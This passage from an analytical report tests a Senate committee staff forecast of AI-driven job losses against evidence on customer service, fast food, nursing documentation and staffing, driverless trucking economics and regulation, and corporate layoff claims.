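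The staff's own example is weaker. Their summary quotes the insurer UnitedHealth Group as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, in a table later in their report, continues "to the best resource during 2025". Directing a call to the right department is much easier than resolving it.

Newer models can do more than route calls. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also led on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, a simulated customer service test in which the model has to use a phone company's software. The test doesn't measure whether real customers would get frustrated and cancel their contracts, so companies will learn more from complaints and repeat calls from their own customers.

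### Fast food

None of these tests involves cooking. To cut fast-food jobs by the predicted 89%, restaurants would need machines that take orders, cook, assemble meals, pack them and clean up.

Taking orders is the easiest part of fast-food work to automate, but it has gone badly at several chains. McDonald's began testing an AI system in drive-throughs in 2021. Its chief executive said then that about 85% of orders were accurate and that workers had to step in on about a fifth. At a restaurant serving 60 cars an hour, a worker would have to step in every five minutes on average, so someone would still have to be available to help with orders. McDonald's ended the test in July 2024, when it covered more than 100 restaurants.

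Presto Automation, which sold a similar system to other chains, disclosed in 2023 that remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of its orders. Taco Bell installed AI voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs. In August 2025, its technology chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was reconsidering where to use the technology and that people might do better at busy restaurants.

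These systems relied on older models, and current models should make fewer mistakes. But even perfect voice ordering would leave most of the job to workers. The person who takes drive-through orders often handles payments and fills drinks at the same time.

Machines have made some progress in kitchens. The salad chain Sweetgreen told investors that its automated assembly line cut labor costs by about seven percentage points of sales. The company had been spending roughly 28% of sales on labor, so it saved about a quarter. Salad is easy to automate because a machine can drop measured portions into a bowl without grilling or wrapping anything, and people still prepare the ingredients.

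Warehouses suit machines better because companies can design the building around them. The staff quoted UPS as saying that automation and other technology had let it deliver the same volume in the last quarter of 2024 with three million fewer hours of work. Those hours equal the work of about 5,800 full-time employees, at a company that employed nearly half a million people. Walmart said that machines handled more than half the volume in its online fulfillment centers. These examples give the staff's figure of 81% for people who move freight by hand more support than their 89% for fast food, although UPS's saving was far smaller than 81%.

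The software that controls robots is improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But a simulation leaves out grease, worn parts and the price of the robot. Robots in the household contest that Nordqvist described still failed most long tasks.

### Which ratings look low, high or untested

| Occupation | Share of jobs lost, according to the staff | How it looks as a rating of what AI can do |
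|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 54% | Probably low |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | Plausible for preparing documents, largely untested for the rest |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | Plausible for routine chats, untested for difficult cases |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 89% | High on current evidence |

The 54% rating for software developers looks low as a measure of what AI can do, because AI can already complete many coding tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and the staff's forecast has nine years left to run. It may not be too low as a prediction of job losses, since cheaper software could lead companies to order more of it. The fast-food rating could still prove right, but only if restaurants go from automating a few parts of the job to automating nearly all of it by 2035.

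If GPT-4.1 rated computer work too low and physical work too high, the errors would partly cancel out in the 97 million total, but the estimates for individual occupations would still be wrong. Six of the 20 occupations in the staff's table consist mainly of handling objects, serving food or cleaning: fast-food workers, freight movers, stockers, janitors, waiters and assemblers. They account for 11.5 million of the table's 32 million predicted losses, and those losses depend on robots that employers have barely begun to buy.

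## Registered nurses

The minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee predicted that the country would lose 1,309,563 registered nursing jobs, or 40% of the total, in ten years. Nursing combines office work, at which AI is improving fast, with physical work that robots can barely do. A nurse may spend ten minutes typing notes and the next ten helping a patient with a new hip get to the bathroom.

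### What machines do now

O*NET OnLine lists 27 tasks for registered nurses. This table sorts ten of those tasks by how much AI and robots contribute in hospitals that use these technologies.

| Task | Machines' part | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Record medical information and vital signs | Do much of it | Software drafts entries and a nurse approves them |
| Maintain reports and records | Do much of it | Software drafts handover notes and a nurse checks them |
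| Monitor and report changes in a patient's condition | Assist | Software flags patients at risk and a nurse goes to look |
| Give medicines and watch for reactions | Assist | Pumps and bar-code scanners help a nurse give the right dose |
| Prepare rooms, instruments and supplies | Assist | Robots fetch some items and people set them up |
| Teach patients and families | Assist | AI agents make some routine phone calls |
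| Change care plans as patients respond | Assist | Software can suggest changes, but clinicians decide |
| Provide care, first aid and immunizations | Don't do | |
| Prepare patients for examinations and treatments | Don't do | |
| Examine and treat patients on the way to the hospital or at disaster sites | Don't do | |

Hospitals don't routinely automate any of these ten tasks fully, but the staff's formula seems to count a task as one-third lost even if a human must stay involved.

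Hospitals have good reason to keep a person checking the work. In O*NET OnLine's survey data, 57% of nurses said an error in their job would have extremely serious consequences.

### How much time AI note-taking saves

AI has made the most progress with record-keeping. "Ambient" software listens while a nurse talks to a patient or describes the care aloud, then drafts entries for the patient's chart.

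The most careful measurement is in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026). Observers timed 52 nurses at 14 German care homes through full morning shifts, before and about eight weeks after the homes introduced a dictation app called voize. Documentation time fell by an average of 15 minutes per shift, or 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 22 minutes. That is about 3% of an eight-hour shift. The study had no comparison group, and the observers worked for the company that makes the app.

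Timing people is still more reliable than asking them how much time they save. In an earlier survey, voize users estimated that they saved an average of 23 minutes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among 252 doctors using AI note-takers. Although 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, their impressions were unrelated to the measured changes.

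*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used computer logs from three hospitals in Taiwan, where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the notes that nurses leave for the next shift. Before the hospitals adopted Gemini, a note took 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per patient on average, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterward it took 1.2 to 2.5 minutes, including the nurse's review. This study had no comparison group either, and its baseline was a single month.

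Across the three hospitals, the software saved 474 to 981 hours a month, roughly the working time of three to six full-time nurses. By May 2025, the same hospitals had taken 480 of their 2,675 acute beds out of use because of a shortage of nurses.

US hospitals report similar savings on weaker evidence. A study at Bon Secours Mercy Health, a hospital system based in Cincinnati, found a saving of 20.6 minutes per 12-hour shift, again about 3%, according to HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing*. The study's higher figure of 36.3 minutes is an extrapolation to a hypothetical system-wide rollout. Its lead author, Brian Weirich, is now chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells this kind of software. *Mercy Advances Groundbreaking AI Tool for Nursing* (Taylor, 2025) reports savings of 8 to 24 minutes per shift at Mercy, a different system, but those figures came from Microsoft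 and cover only the nurses who used its software heavily.

Ambient software may suit nurses less well than doctors. OR Manager (2025) notes that nurses do much of their work silently, and a microphone can't record a dressing change unless the nurse describes it. Nurses also have to keep checking the drafts. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of hospital technology, warns that AI-written notes can contain invented details and leave out real ones.

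A randomized trial at the University of Wisconsin, *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*, should give a better answer. The researchers plan to enroll about 250 nurses and nursing assistants. They will randomly assign hospital units to start using the software in week 8, 11 or 14, so they can compare units that have it with units still waiting. The trial is enrolling and has no results yet.

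Future software will probably save more than 3%, but automating note-taking alone can't save 40%. Chen and colleagues cite a review that found documentation takes 13% to 31% of nurses' working time. Even if AI did all of it and nobody had to check it, at least 69% of the work would remain. To reach the staff's figure, machines would have to take over much of bedside care, or hospitals would have to provide less of it.

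### Warning systems, robots and phone calls

Early-warning software has stronger evidence than note-taking does. In 2025, Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues published a trial of CONCERN, which uses nurses' charting patterns to estimate the risk that a patient will get worse. A worried nurse tends to check on a patient and write notes more often than the rules require, and the software detects that pattern. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with more than 60,000 patient stays, to use CONCERN or carry on as usual. Patients in the CONCERN units had shorter stays and a 36% lower risk of death. They were also 25% more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly, perhaps because doctors acted sooner.

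CONCERN saves lives by passing on a nurse's worry to the rest of the team, so it depends on nurses at the bedside noticing that something is wrong. A hospital that used it to justify having fewer nurses would weaken the signal the system relies on. Some other warning systems work less well. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases.

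Robots mostly save nurses some walking. Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm, carries medicines, supplies and lab samples around some US hospitals. Foxconn estimates that its own robot, Nurabot, which a hospital in Taiwan has tested, could cut nurses' workload by up to 30%. Both robots run errands, and neither can wash a patient or put in a drip.

AI agents that call patients compete with nurses more directly. In 2024 the startup Hippocratic AI offered them for $9 an hour. The median registered nurse earns $46.90 an hour, according to WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook*, which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics data. WellSpan Health, a Pennsylvania hospital system, used one of these agents to call patients about colon cancer screening. About 18% of Spanish speakers and 7% of English speakers agreed to take a home test. The study didn't compare the agent with human callers, and nurses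 might have been too busy to make most of those calls.

### Nurses on a screen

In virtual nursing, a registered nurse in another location talks to hospital patients by video. The remote nurse might take a medical history or explain how to care for a wound at home, while a nurse on the ward does the physical work. According to *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, some hospital leaders change how they use nurses to keep them from quitting or give them more support, and some do it to reduce the number needed at the bedside.

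The published results are mostly about quality. *Association of virtual nursing implementation with documentation completeness and interruptions* compared admission assessments at two emergency departments. Virtual nurses completed more of the assessment and had fewer interruptions than nurses in the room, but took about three minutes longer. Bedside nurses therefore gain time, although each assessment takes more nursing time overall.

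*Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions* reports a much larger effect at nine hospitals. It compared 4,662 patients who had a virtual nurse for their discharge with 4,662 similar patients who had a nurse in the room. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the virtual group returned to an emergency department, compared with 13.3% of the in-person group. The difference seems too large to be explained by a better discharge conversation. The researchers matched patients on their recorded risks, but staff may have chosen the more alert and stable ones for video.

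*Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* reports that staff at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York at first resisted virtual nursing but came to accept it, though only 16 of the 33 people the researchers approached agreed to an interview.

### How many nurses the country will need

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects nursing employment to keep growing, rising 5.6% from 3,465,400 in 2025 to 3,660,100 in 2035, according to WageDex. The bureau attributes the growth in health care to an aging population and more chronic illness, such as heart disease and diabetes. These pressures will continue whatever happens to AI, but the bureau assumes that technology will advance at its past pace, so its projection doesn't rule out the staff's prediction.

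Employers could cut as many nursing jobs as the staff predicted without laying anyone off. WageDex lists 180,800 openings a year, about 89% of them to replace nurses who change occupation or stop working. That makes about 1.6 million replacements over the decade, compared with the 1.3 million jobs the staff predicted would be lost. If employers left four out of five of those replacement positions empty, nursing would shrink by about 1.3 million jobs, and new graduates who couldn't find work would suffer most.

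But employers are currently trying to fill those positions. *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025), from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), projects a nursing shortage through 2038. The shortage is 8% in 2028 and 3% in 2038, the latter equivalent to 108,960 full-time nurses. If AI saved every nurse 3% of their time, roughly what the note-taking studies found, it would close the 2038 gap almost exactly without eliminating any nurse's job.

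The national figure averages over large local differences. HRSA expects California to have 22% fewer nurses than it needs in 2038 and Wyoming to have 79% more. Rural areas will have larger shortages than cities, so software that saves time in a well-staffed city hospital may do little where the shortage is worst.

The shortage may also be easing. The number of registered nurses grew 9.4% between 2020 and 2024, according to HRSA's *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025*. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Shortage factsheet* gives the vacancy rate in acute care as 8.6%, down from 9.6% in 2024. But Becker's Hospital Review's *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand to swell* cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of nurses planned to retire or leave within five years. People don't always act on such plans, but if even half of these nurses did, hospitals would have trouble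 replacing them.

### Where the saved time goes

A hospital can use the time AI saves to give patients more care, to cope with vacancies or to employ fewer nurses. Employing fewer nurses is difficult because AI saves minutes at a time, while hospitals schedule nurses in shifts.

Suppose a ward has six nurses on 12-hour shifts. To manage with five, the hospital would have to save two hours of work per nurse. The software at Bon Secours saved about 20 minutes. At that rate, it would take about 35 nurses on the same shift to save the work of one, and the time saved would be spread over several wards. Until the savings get much larger, nurses are more likely to use the time for patients or to go home on time. Mercy reported a 29% drop in one measure of overtime, though this figure also came from Microsoft.

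Virtual nursing can combine scattered minutes of nurses' time into whole jobs. A registered nurse still does the work, but one remote nurse can handle discharges for many wards, which might eventually let each ward run with fewer people. Virtual nursing is therefore more likely than note-taking to lead to smaller nursing staffs.

California law has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004. The limit on general medical and surgical wards is five, so the ward in the example would need six nurses no matter how much time it saved. Oregon passed its own limits in 2023, but most states have none. Licensing and title rules give nurses less protection, because they restrict who can do the work but don't require a hospital to have a set number of nurses on duty. The BLS notes that registered nurses need a state license, and Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from using the title of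 nurse.

Doctors' and nurses' work is also paid for differently. Doctors often bill by the visit, so they can turn saved time into income. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that AI note-takers cut documentation by 16 minutes a day and that clinicians saw about half a patient more per week. Hospitals usually can't bill separately for bedside nursing, and Medicare pays them a fixed amount for most stays. A hospital therefore earns nothing directly when a nurse spends ten more minutes with a patient, but it saves a salary if it employs one fewer nurse.

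Lower costs also won't create much extra demand for nurses. In the translator example, customers bought more pages when the price fell, but the number of heart attacks doesn't rise when hospital care gets cheaper. If AI ever saved nurses several hours per shift, their jobs would depend mainly on the aging population, the nursing shortage and staffing rules.

### The unions' case and the hospitals' reply

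National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, argues that hospitals are already using AI to reduce staffing. Its main concern is software that estimates how much care each patient needs, which managers can use to decide how many nurses to schedule. In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, half said their employer used such software, and about two-thirds of those said its estimates didn't match their own judgment. Nurses who distrust AI may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The union also disputes that the country lacks nurses. It says hospitals have made working conditions so bad that many nurses won't take the jobs.

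Hospitals reply that they are using AI to make the work bearable. Cheryl Denison, who helps run the Mercy project, told Taylor that it aims to ease nurses' burdens. When nurses protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in 2024, the company said that its AI tools don't make medical decisions. The American Hospital Association opposes fixed staffing ratios because they ignore differences between patients and could force hospitals to close beds when they can't find enough nurses.

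The Bon Secours study gives the unions some grounds for suspicion. According to the study, saving 36 minutes per shift would make the software "economically actionable", and Bon Secours managers made using the software mandatory. HealthExec's account doesn't mention any nursing jobs cut as a result. A hospital that wants to reassure its nurses could promise in writing to keep staffing the same, as the unions have begun to ask.

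Nearly 15,000 nurses at three New York City hospital systems went on strike in January 2026, and limits on AI were among their demands. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the contracts it won included safeguards on AI for the first time, along with enforceable staffing standards. The staffing standards may protect more jobs than the AI safeguards, since they apply to cuts made to save money as well as cuts made because of AI.

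Another union, 1199SEIU, runs training funds jointly with employers. *How To Support Health Care Workers Amid AI Disruption*, from the Center for American Progress, presents these funds as a model for helping health workers adapt. Training can prepare a nurse to work by video or supervise software, but it can't stop a hospital from cutting a ward from six nurses to five if it thinks five could run it.

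## Truck drivers

*Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reported in October 2026 that trucks with nobody in the cab now carry freight on Texas highways. The Senate staff predicted that machines would replace 1,031,940 heavy and tractor-trailer drivers, or 47% of them, in ten years. (Frey and Osborne's 47% is a separate estimate for the whole economy.) The technology works on some roads, but it is harder to say how much of drivers' work is on those roads and how fast manufacturers could build the trucks.

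### The parts of the job

The staff's score for truck drivers depends mostly on tasks other than driving, but companies have automated the driving first and left most of the other tasks to people.

| Part of the job | What driverless trucks do in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | Nearly all of it, on selected routes | Monitor trips remotely |
| City driving | Short stretches near the highway | Most local pickups and deliveries |
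| Backing and docking | Little at customers' loading docks | Nearly all of it |
| Inspection and repair | Sensors report some faults | Check the truck before it leaves, fix breakdowns |
| Loading and securing cargo | Nothing | All of it |
| Paperwork | Software keeps logs and delivery records | Sort out missing or damaged goods |
| Dealing with customers | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Some of this work moves to other employees when a truck has no driver. If a tire blows out on an Aurora truck, the company sends someone to deal with it, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). But one roadside crew can cover many trucks, so the work needs fewer people than it did when every truck had a driver.

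Drivers' duties also vary a lot. A driver who hauls sealed trailers between warehouses may never touch the cargo, while a flatbed driver spends part of the day chaining down steel. The warehouse driver's job is much easier to automate, but O*NET lists the same tasks for both.

### How transfer hubs work

Most plans for driverless freight have relied on transfer hubs, depots beside the highway. A local driver takes a loaded trailer from a warehouse to the nearest hub. Staff there inspect the trailer and attach it to a driverless truck, which hauls it to a hub near its destination. A second local driver takes it the rest of the way.

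The savings depend on distance. The table is based on an assumed average highway speed of 55 miles an hour and an assumed hour of a driver's time at each end of the trip, with or without hubs. Each handover at a hub adds half an hour of someone's work.

| Highway distance | Hours of work without hubs | Hours of work with hubs | Labor saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 3.8 | 3 | 21% |
| 240 miles (Dallas to Houston) | 6.4 | 3 | 53% |
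| 600 miles (Fort Worth to El Paso) | 12.9 | 3 | 77% |

On the 100-mile trip, the cost of running two hubs could easily exceed the value of 50 minutes of a driver's time. The 600-mile trip is far more attractive to automate, and so are longer ones, because federal rules require drivers to rest for ten hours after driving for 11. A 1,000-mile trip takes about 18 hours of driving, so a person working alone needs at least 28 hours. A driverless truck could finish it in about 18, plus any fuel stops.

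Hubs may be temporary. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes progress in complex, low-speed settings and tests of driving through weigh stations. If trucks become able to drive themselves to customers' docks, local driving jobs will be at risk too.

### Where driverless trucking stands

Self-driving trucks have seemed close to success for about a decade. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and research projects. Embark closed in 2023, and Waymo shelved its trucks the same year to focus on taxis.

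The leading surviving company is Aurora, based in Pittsburgh. In May 2025, Aurora (2025) announced the first commercial driverless heavy-truck service on US public roads, between Dallas and Houston. By the end of June 2026, it had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles and opened ten routes across the Sun Belt, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

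Aurora's total of driverless miles appears to include many trips with a person aboard. A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs of Paccar's trucks, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora's software kept doing the driving, and Aurora kept counting the miles. Aurora then bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, so that it could run them without an observer, and introduced them in July 2026. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that month that the company had 25 trucks operating, of which "a handful" were the new ones.

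Aurora's driverless fleet is growing quickly. It had three trucks in July 2025 (Aurora, 2025), and Urmson expects a couple of hundred by the end of 2026. The carrier Hirschbach plans to add 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028.

But driverless trucks still carry very little freight. Aurora had reported 370,000 driverless miles by early May 2026 and added about 70,000 over the next eight weeks, a distance that four or five long-haul drivers could have covered in that time.

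Other companies are further behind on public highways:

- Kodiak has run trucks with nobody aboard for an oilfield supplier in west Texas since about the start of 2025, largely on private roads. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October 2026 that its founder was giving priority to highways.
- Waabi, a Canadian company that works with Volvo, had planned to send trucks out without drivers in Texas by the end of 2025 but missed that date.
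- Volvo plans to start driverless operations with its own factory-built trucks in early 2027.
- Paccar, which makes roughly three in ten of the heavy trucks sold in the US and Canada, says it isn't ready to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks.

### The safety record

Aurora says its trucks caused no collisions in their first 370,000 driverless miles (MarketBeat, 2026). That is encouraging, but the distance is too short to prove much. When something hasn't happened in *n* miles, a standard rule puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For Aurora, that limit is one collision every 123,000 miles, little more than a long-haul trucker drives in a year. The true rate could be far lower, but showing that would take more driverless miles.

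The record is even less informative about deaths. Heavy trucks in the US are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so by this rule Aurora would need to drive about 180 million miles without one to show that it at least matches human drivers. Two hundred trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would take four and a half years to cover that distance.

The company's count also leaves out collisions it attributes to other drivers. This is reasonable if a car runs into a parked truck, but less so if a car rear-ends a truck that braked in a way no human driver would. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes the trucks as courteous, making room for cars merging onto a crowded interstate.

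### What a driverless mile costs

The Senate HELP Committee staff quoted Aurora's promise to investors that it could "reduce customers' driver costs by ~24-40%" as evidence that the industry wants to pay workers less. That is a fair use of the quote, but the promise doesn't mean that hauling freight would become 24% to 40% cheaper, because the driver is only part of the cost.

The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, put the average cost of running a truck at about $2.26 a mile in 2024. Drivers' pay and benefits made up almost exactly $1 of that. A saving of 24 to 40 cents a mile would cut the total by 11% to 18%.

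Aurora's prices suggest a smaller saving. From 2027, it wants to charge carriers more than $0.85 a mile for the driving system in trucks they own, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. A carrier that spends $1 a mile on drivers would save less than 15%. To save 24%, it would have to be spending at least $1.12 a mile, and to save 40%, at least $1.42. The average carrier spends less than either amount, though some may spend that much once they include recruitment and training.

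Carriers may care more about time than wages. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile for its full service, or about 200,000 miles per truck per year. Aurora trucks at the carrier Werner have averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, close to that pace. A long-haul driver working alone covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so a carrier could move the same freight with half as many trucks.

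These prices are also relevant to the staff's argument about who benefits. Even if carriers save the full 24% to 40%, Aurora collects 60 to 76 cents of every dollar they stop paying drivers. Freight gets only slightly cheaper, so customers have little reason to ship much more of it and create other trucking jobs. More competition among driverless companies would lower the price, but Aurora currently has few rivals on the highway. Aurora also needs the money, since it lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

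### From 200 trucks to half a million

If each driverless truck does the work of two drivers, replacing 1,031,940 of them would take about 516,000 trucks. Starting from the 200 that Aurora hopes to have at the end of 2026, the fleet would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year until the end of 2035:

$$200 \times g^{9} = 516{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \approx 2.4$$

With only one driver replaced per truck, the figure rises to 2.6.

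Aurora grew faster than that between July 2025 and July 2026, when its fleet went from three trucks to 25, but that took only 22 more trucks. On the required path, the industry's fleet would reach about 2,700 trucks in 2029, 38,000 in 2032 and 516,000 in 2035. The industry would have to add about 300,000 in the final year alone, more than the roughly 250,000 new heavy trucks of every kind that Americans buy in a normal year. Converting older trucks could make up some of the difference.

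A steadier build-up would add about 57,000 driverless trucks every year from 2027. Roush, which fits Aurora's system to the International trucks, hopes to be fitting 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, it would fit 9,000 trucks in nine years, enough to replace about 18,000 drivers, or less than 1% of the occupation.

On this path, even a fleet on course to replace a million drivers would have replaced only about 75,000 by the end of 2032, so a small fleet today doesn't disprove the staff's prediction. The stronger evidence against it is the size of the factories required and the need to start building them several years in advance.

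TribLive cites a much lower forecast from McKinsey, which expects 13% of heavy trucks on US roads to be self-driving by 2035. If those trucks replaced 13% of drivers, about 290,000 people would lose their jobs. If each truck replaced two drivers, the figure could approach 575,000, which is still only slightly more than half the staff's estimate.

### How many jobs are open to automation

Researchers who have studied trucking start by asking which drivers work mainly on highways. In *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020), Gittleman and Monaco, who had both worked as economists at the BLS, checked popular claims that automation would eliminate two or three million trucking jobs. They found that those claims often counted delivery drivers as heavy truck drivers, ignored the work drivers do outside the cab and assumed that automated trucks would soon handle every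 kind of road. They estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs could be automated.

Viscelli, a sociologist who drove trucks for his research, reached a similar total in *Driverless? Autonomous Trucks and the Future of the American Trucker* (2018). He considered which parts of the industry could use hubs and counted 294,000 jobs at risk. About 211,000 were with companies that haul full trailers over long distances, where pay is modest and drivers quit often. The other 83,000 were better-paid jobs moving parcels and smaller shipments between terminals. Viscelli also expected hubs to create many local driving jobs, but warned that these could pay badly, as trucking jobs at ports often do, unless governments intervened.

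*Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (Mohan and Vaishnav, 2022) gives the highest percentage. It uses federal shipment data to estimate what share of long-haul driving hours a hub system could take over. The estimate is up to 94% if automated trucks could operate in all weather, but 10% if they could operate only in the southern states where companies were testing them.

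The 94% and 10% figures are shares of long-haul hours, not of all truck drivers. Applying them to Gittleman and Monaco's 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs would give a loss of roughly 280,000 to 380,000 jobs at 94% and 30,000 to 40,000 at 10%. These conversions are rough because the studies define long-haul work differently.

| Estimate | What it covers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mohan and Vaishnav, southern states only | 10% of long-haul hours | 30,000–40,000 (converted) |
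| Mohan and Vaishnav, all weather | Up to 94% of long-haul hours | 280,000–380,000 (converted) |
| Viscelli | Long-distance jobs suited to hubs | 294,000 |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Long-haul jobs open to automation | 300,000–400,000 |
| Senate HELP Committee minority staff | All heavy truck driving | 1,031,940 |

Despite their different headline numbers, the three studies disagree mostly about weather, and Aurora's routes are still in the southern states on which the 10% figure is based. Even if every long-haul job in Gittleman and Monaco's estimate disappeared, reaching the staff's total would require another 630,000 to 730,000 job losses among drivers who work locally or over shorter distances, where hubs save little labor.

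The older studies may have overstated how much city driving would limit self-driving trucks. Waymo's taxis now drive around San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. A truck with a 53-foot trailer is harder to turn and park than a taxi, and it still needs someone to handle the cargo. But city driving no longer looks like a permanent barrier, and the staff's forecast runs to 2035.

None of these estimates measures how many drivers would be laid off. A 2021 study for the US Department of Transportation found that ordinary turnover among long-haul drivers would absorb the job losses unless companies adopted the technology quickly.

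### Rules and the fight over the empty cab

No federal law requires a person in the cab, but federal trucking rules are written as if one is there. When a truck breaks down on a highway, for example, somebody has to set out warning triangles behind it. In October 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in Congress in July 2025, proposed national rules for driverless trucks that would override state restrictions.

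In the meantime, states have made most of the decisions. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorization before operating them commercially. California banned even testing autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. They must keep a safety driver behind the wheel, and they can't test on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless the truck is taking a direct route.

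The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, want a person aboard self-driving trucks permanently. They argue that an 80,000-pound truck is too dangerous to leave to software and that the technology threatens good jobs. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring a human safety operator, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. On 5 August 2026, the union's California branch asked a court to overturn the new testing rules, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles hadn't properly studied the rules' economic impact or the risk to other road users.

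Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the California rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Companies also argue that driverless trucks fill a gap instead of taking jobs. Aurora said in an announcement about a new customer that freight between Dallas and Laredo is growing faster than the capacity to carry it.

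The shortage argument is weaker than the industry suggests. Burks and Monaco (2019), writing in the BLS's journal, found that the market for truck drivers works much like other labor markets, so higher pay should attract more drivers. Kodiak's investor presentation, which the Senate staff reproduced, lists the increase in driver wages since 2014 as part of "the problem". Carriers may reasonably see it that way, but rising wages are usually how a labor shortage ends.

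The union's safety argument is strongest now, while driverless trucks have a short record. It would weaken if they drove hundreds of millions of miles with a lower crash rate than human drivers. A permanent requirement to keep a paid person in the cab would then mainly protect jobs. It would do so effectively, because carriers would lose most of the savings on wages. They might still save some time if the law let that person sleep while the truck drove.

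### The official projection for drivers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in transportation and warehousing to grow by 3.1% from 2025 to 2035, as online shopping increases deliveries. That sector includes warehouse workers and couriers as well as truckers, but excludes truckers who work directly for manufacturers and shops. In its previous projections, the bureau expected the number of heavy truck drivers to grow by about 4% from 2024 to 2034. Growth of 3% to 4% would add roughly 70,000 to 90,000 drivers to the 2.2 million, whereas the Senate staff predicted a loss of more than a million.

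This projection would be too high if driverless trucking expanded suddenly. As in nursing, even large cuts wouldn't necessarily require layoffs. The bureau expected nearly 240,000 openings for heavy truck drivers each year, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. Carriers could therefore eliminate a million jobs in a decade by leaving about two in five of those openings unfilled. But turnover is highest in long-haul trucking, and a driver with a family and 20 years in a well-paid terminal-to-terminal job is much less likely to leave voluntarily.

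## What employment and layoff records show so far

Driverless trucks have replaced very few drivers so far, but the Senate HELP Committee staff argued that big employers in other industries had already begun replacing people with AI. The staff reviewed company filings and calls with investors, then listed what each company said about AI beside its job cuts, profits and executive pay.

### The companies in the staff report

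| Company | What it said about AI or automation | Job cuts the staff listed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AI should shrink its corporate workforce in the next few years | 27,000 since 2022 |
| Walmart | Machines handle over half of its fulfillment-center volume | 70,000 over five years |
| JPMorgan Chase | Operations staff should fall by about 10% in five years | 1,000 planned in February 2025 |
| UnitedHealth Group | AI would direct over half of its calls | Buyout offers, to cut at least 30,000 |

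In the passages the staff quoted, none of the four companies said that AI had caused those cuts, though readers who see the two columns together will naturally connect them.

Amazon had announced all 27,000 of its job cuts by March 2023, only four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is too early for AI to explain them. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, didn't predict that AI would shrink the corporate workforce until June 2025. Amazon's later cuts fit his prediction better. By early 2026 it had cut more than 30,000 further jobs, according to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, though the company said it was reducing bureaucracy. Outsiders can't tell whether AI made some of those employees unnecessary or Amazon simply had too many of them.

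Walmart is a better example of automation, because warehouse machines could plausibly help it sell more with fewer people. It cut 70,000 jobs while its revenue grew by $150 billion. But the cuts averaged about 14,000 jobs a year, less than 1% of its roughly 2.1 million workers. The staff also quoted Walmart's chief executive as saying that AI would change "literally every job". In the *Wall Street Journal* article they cited for that remark, Walmart said it expected its total headcount to stay about the same for three years.

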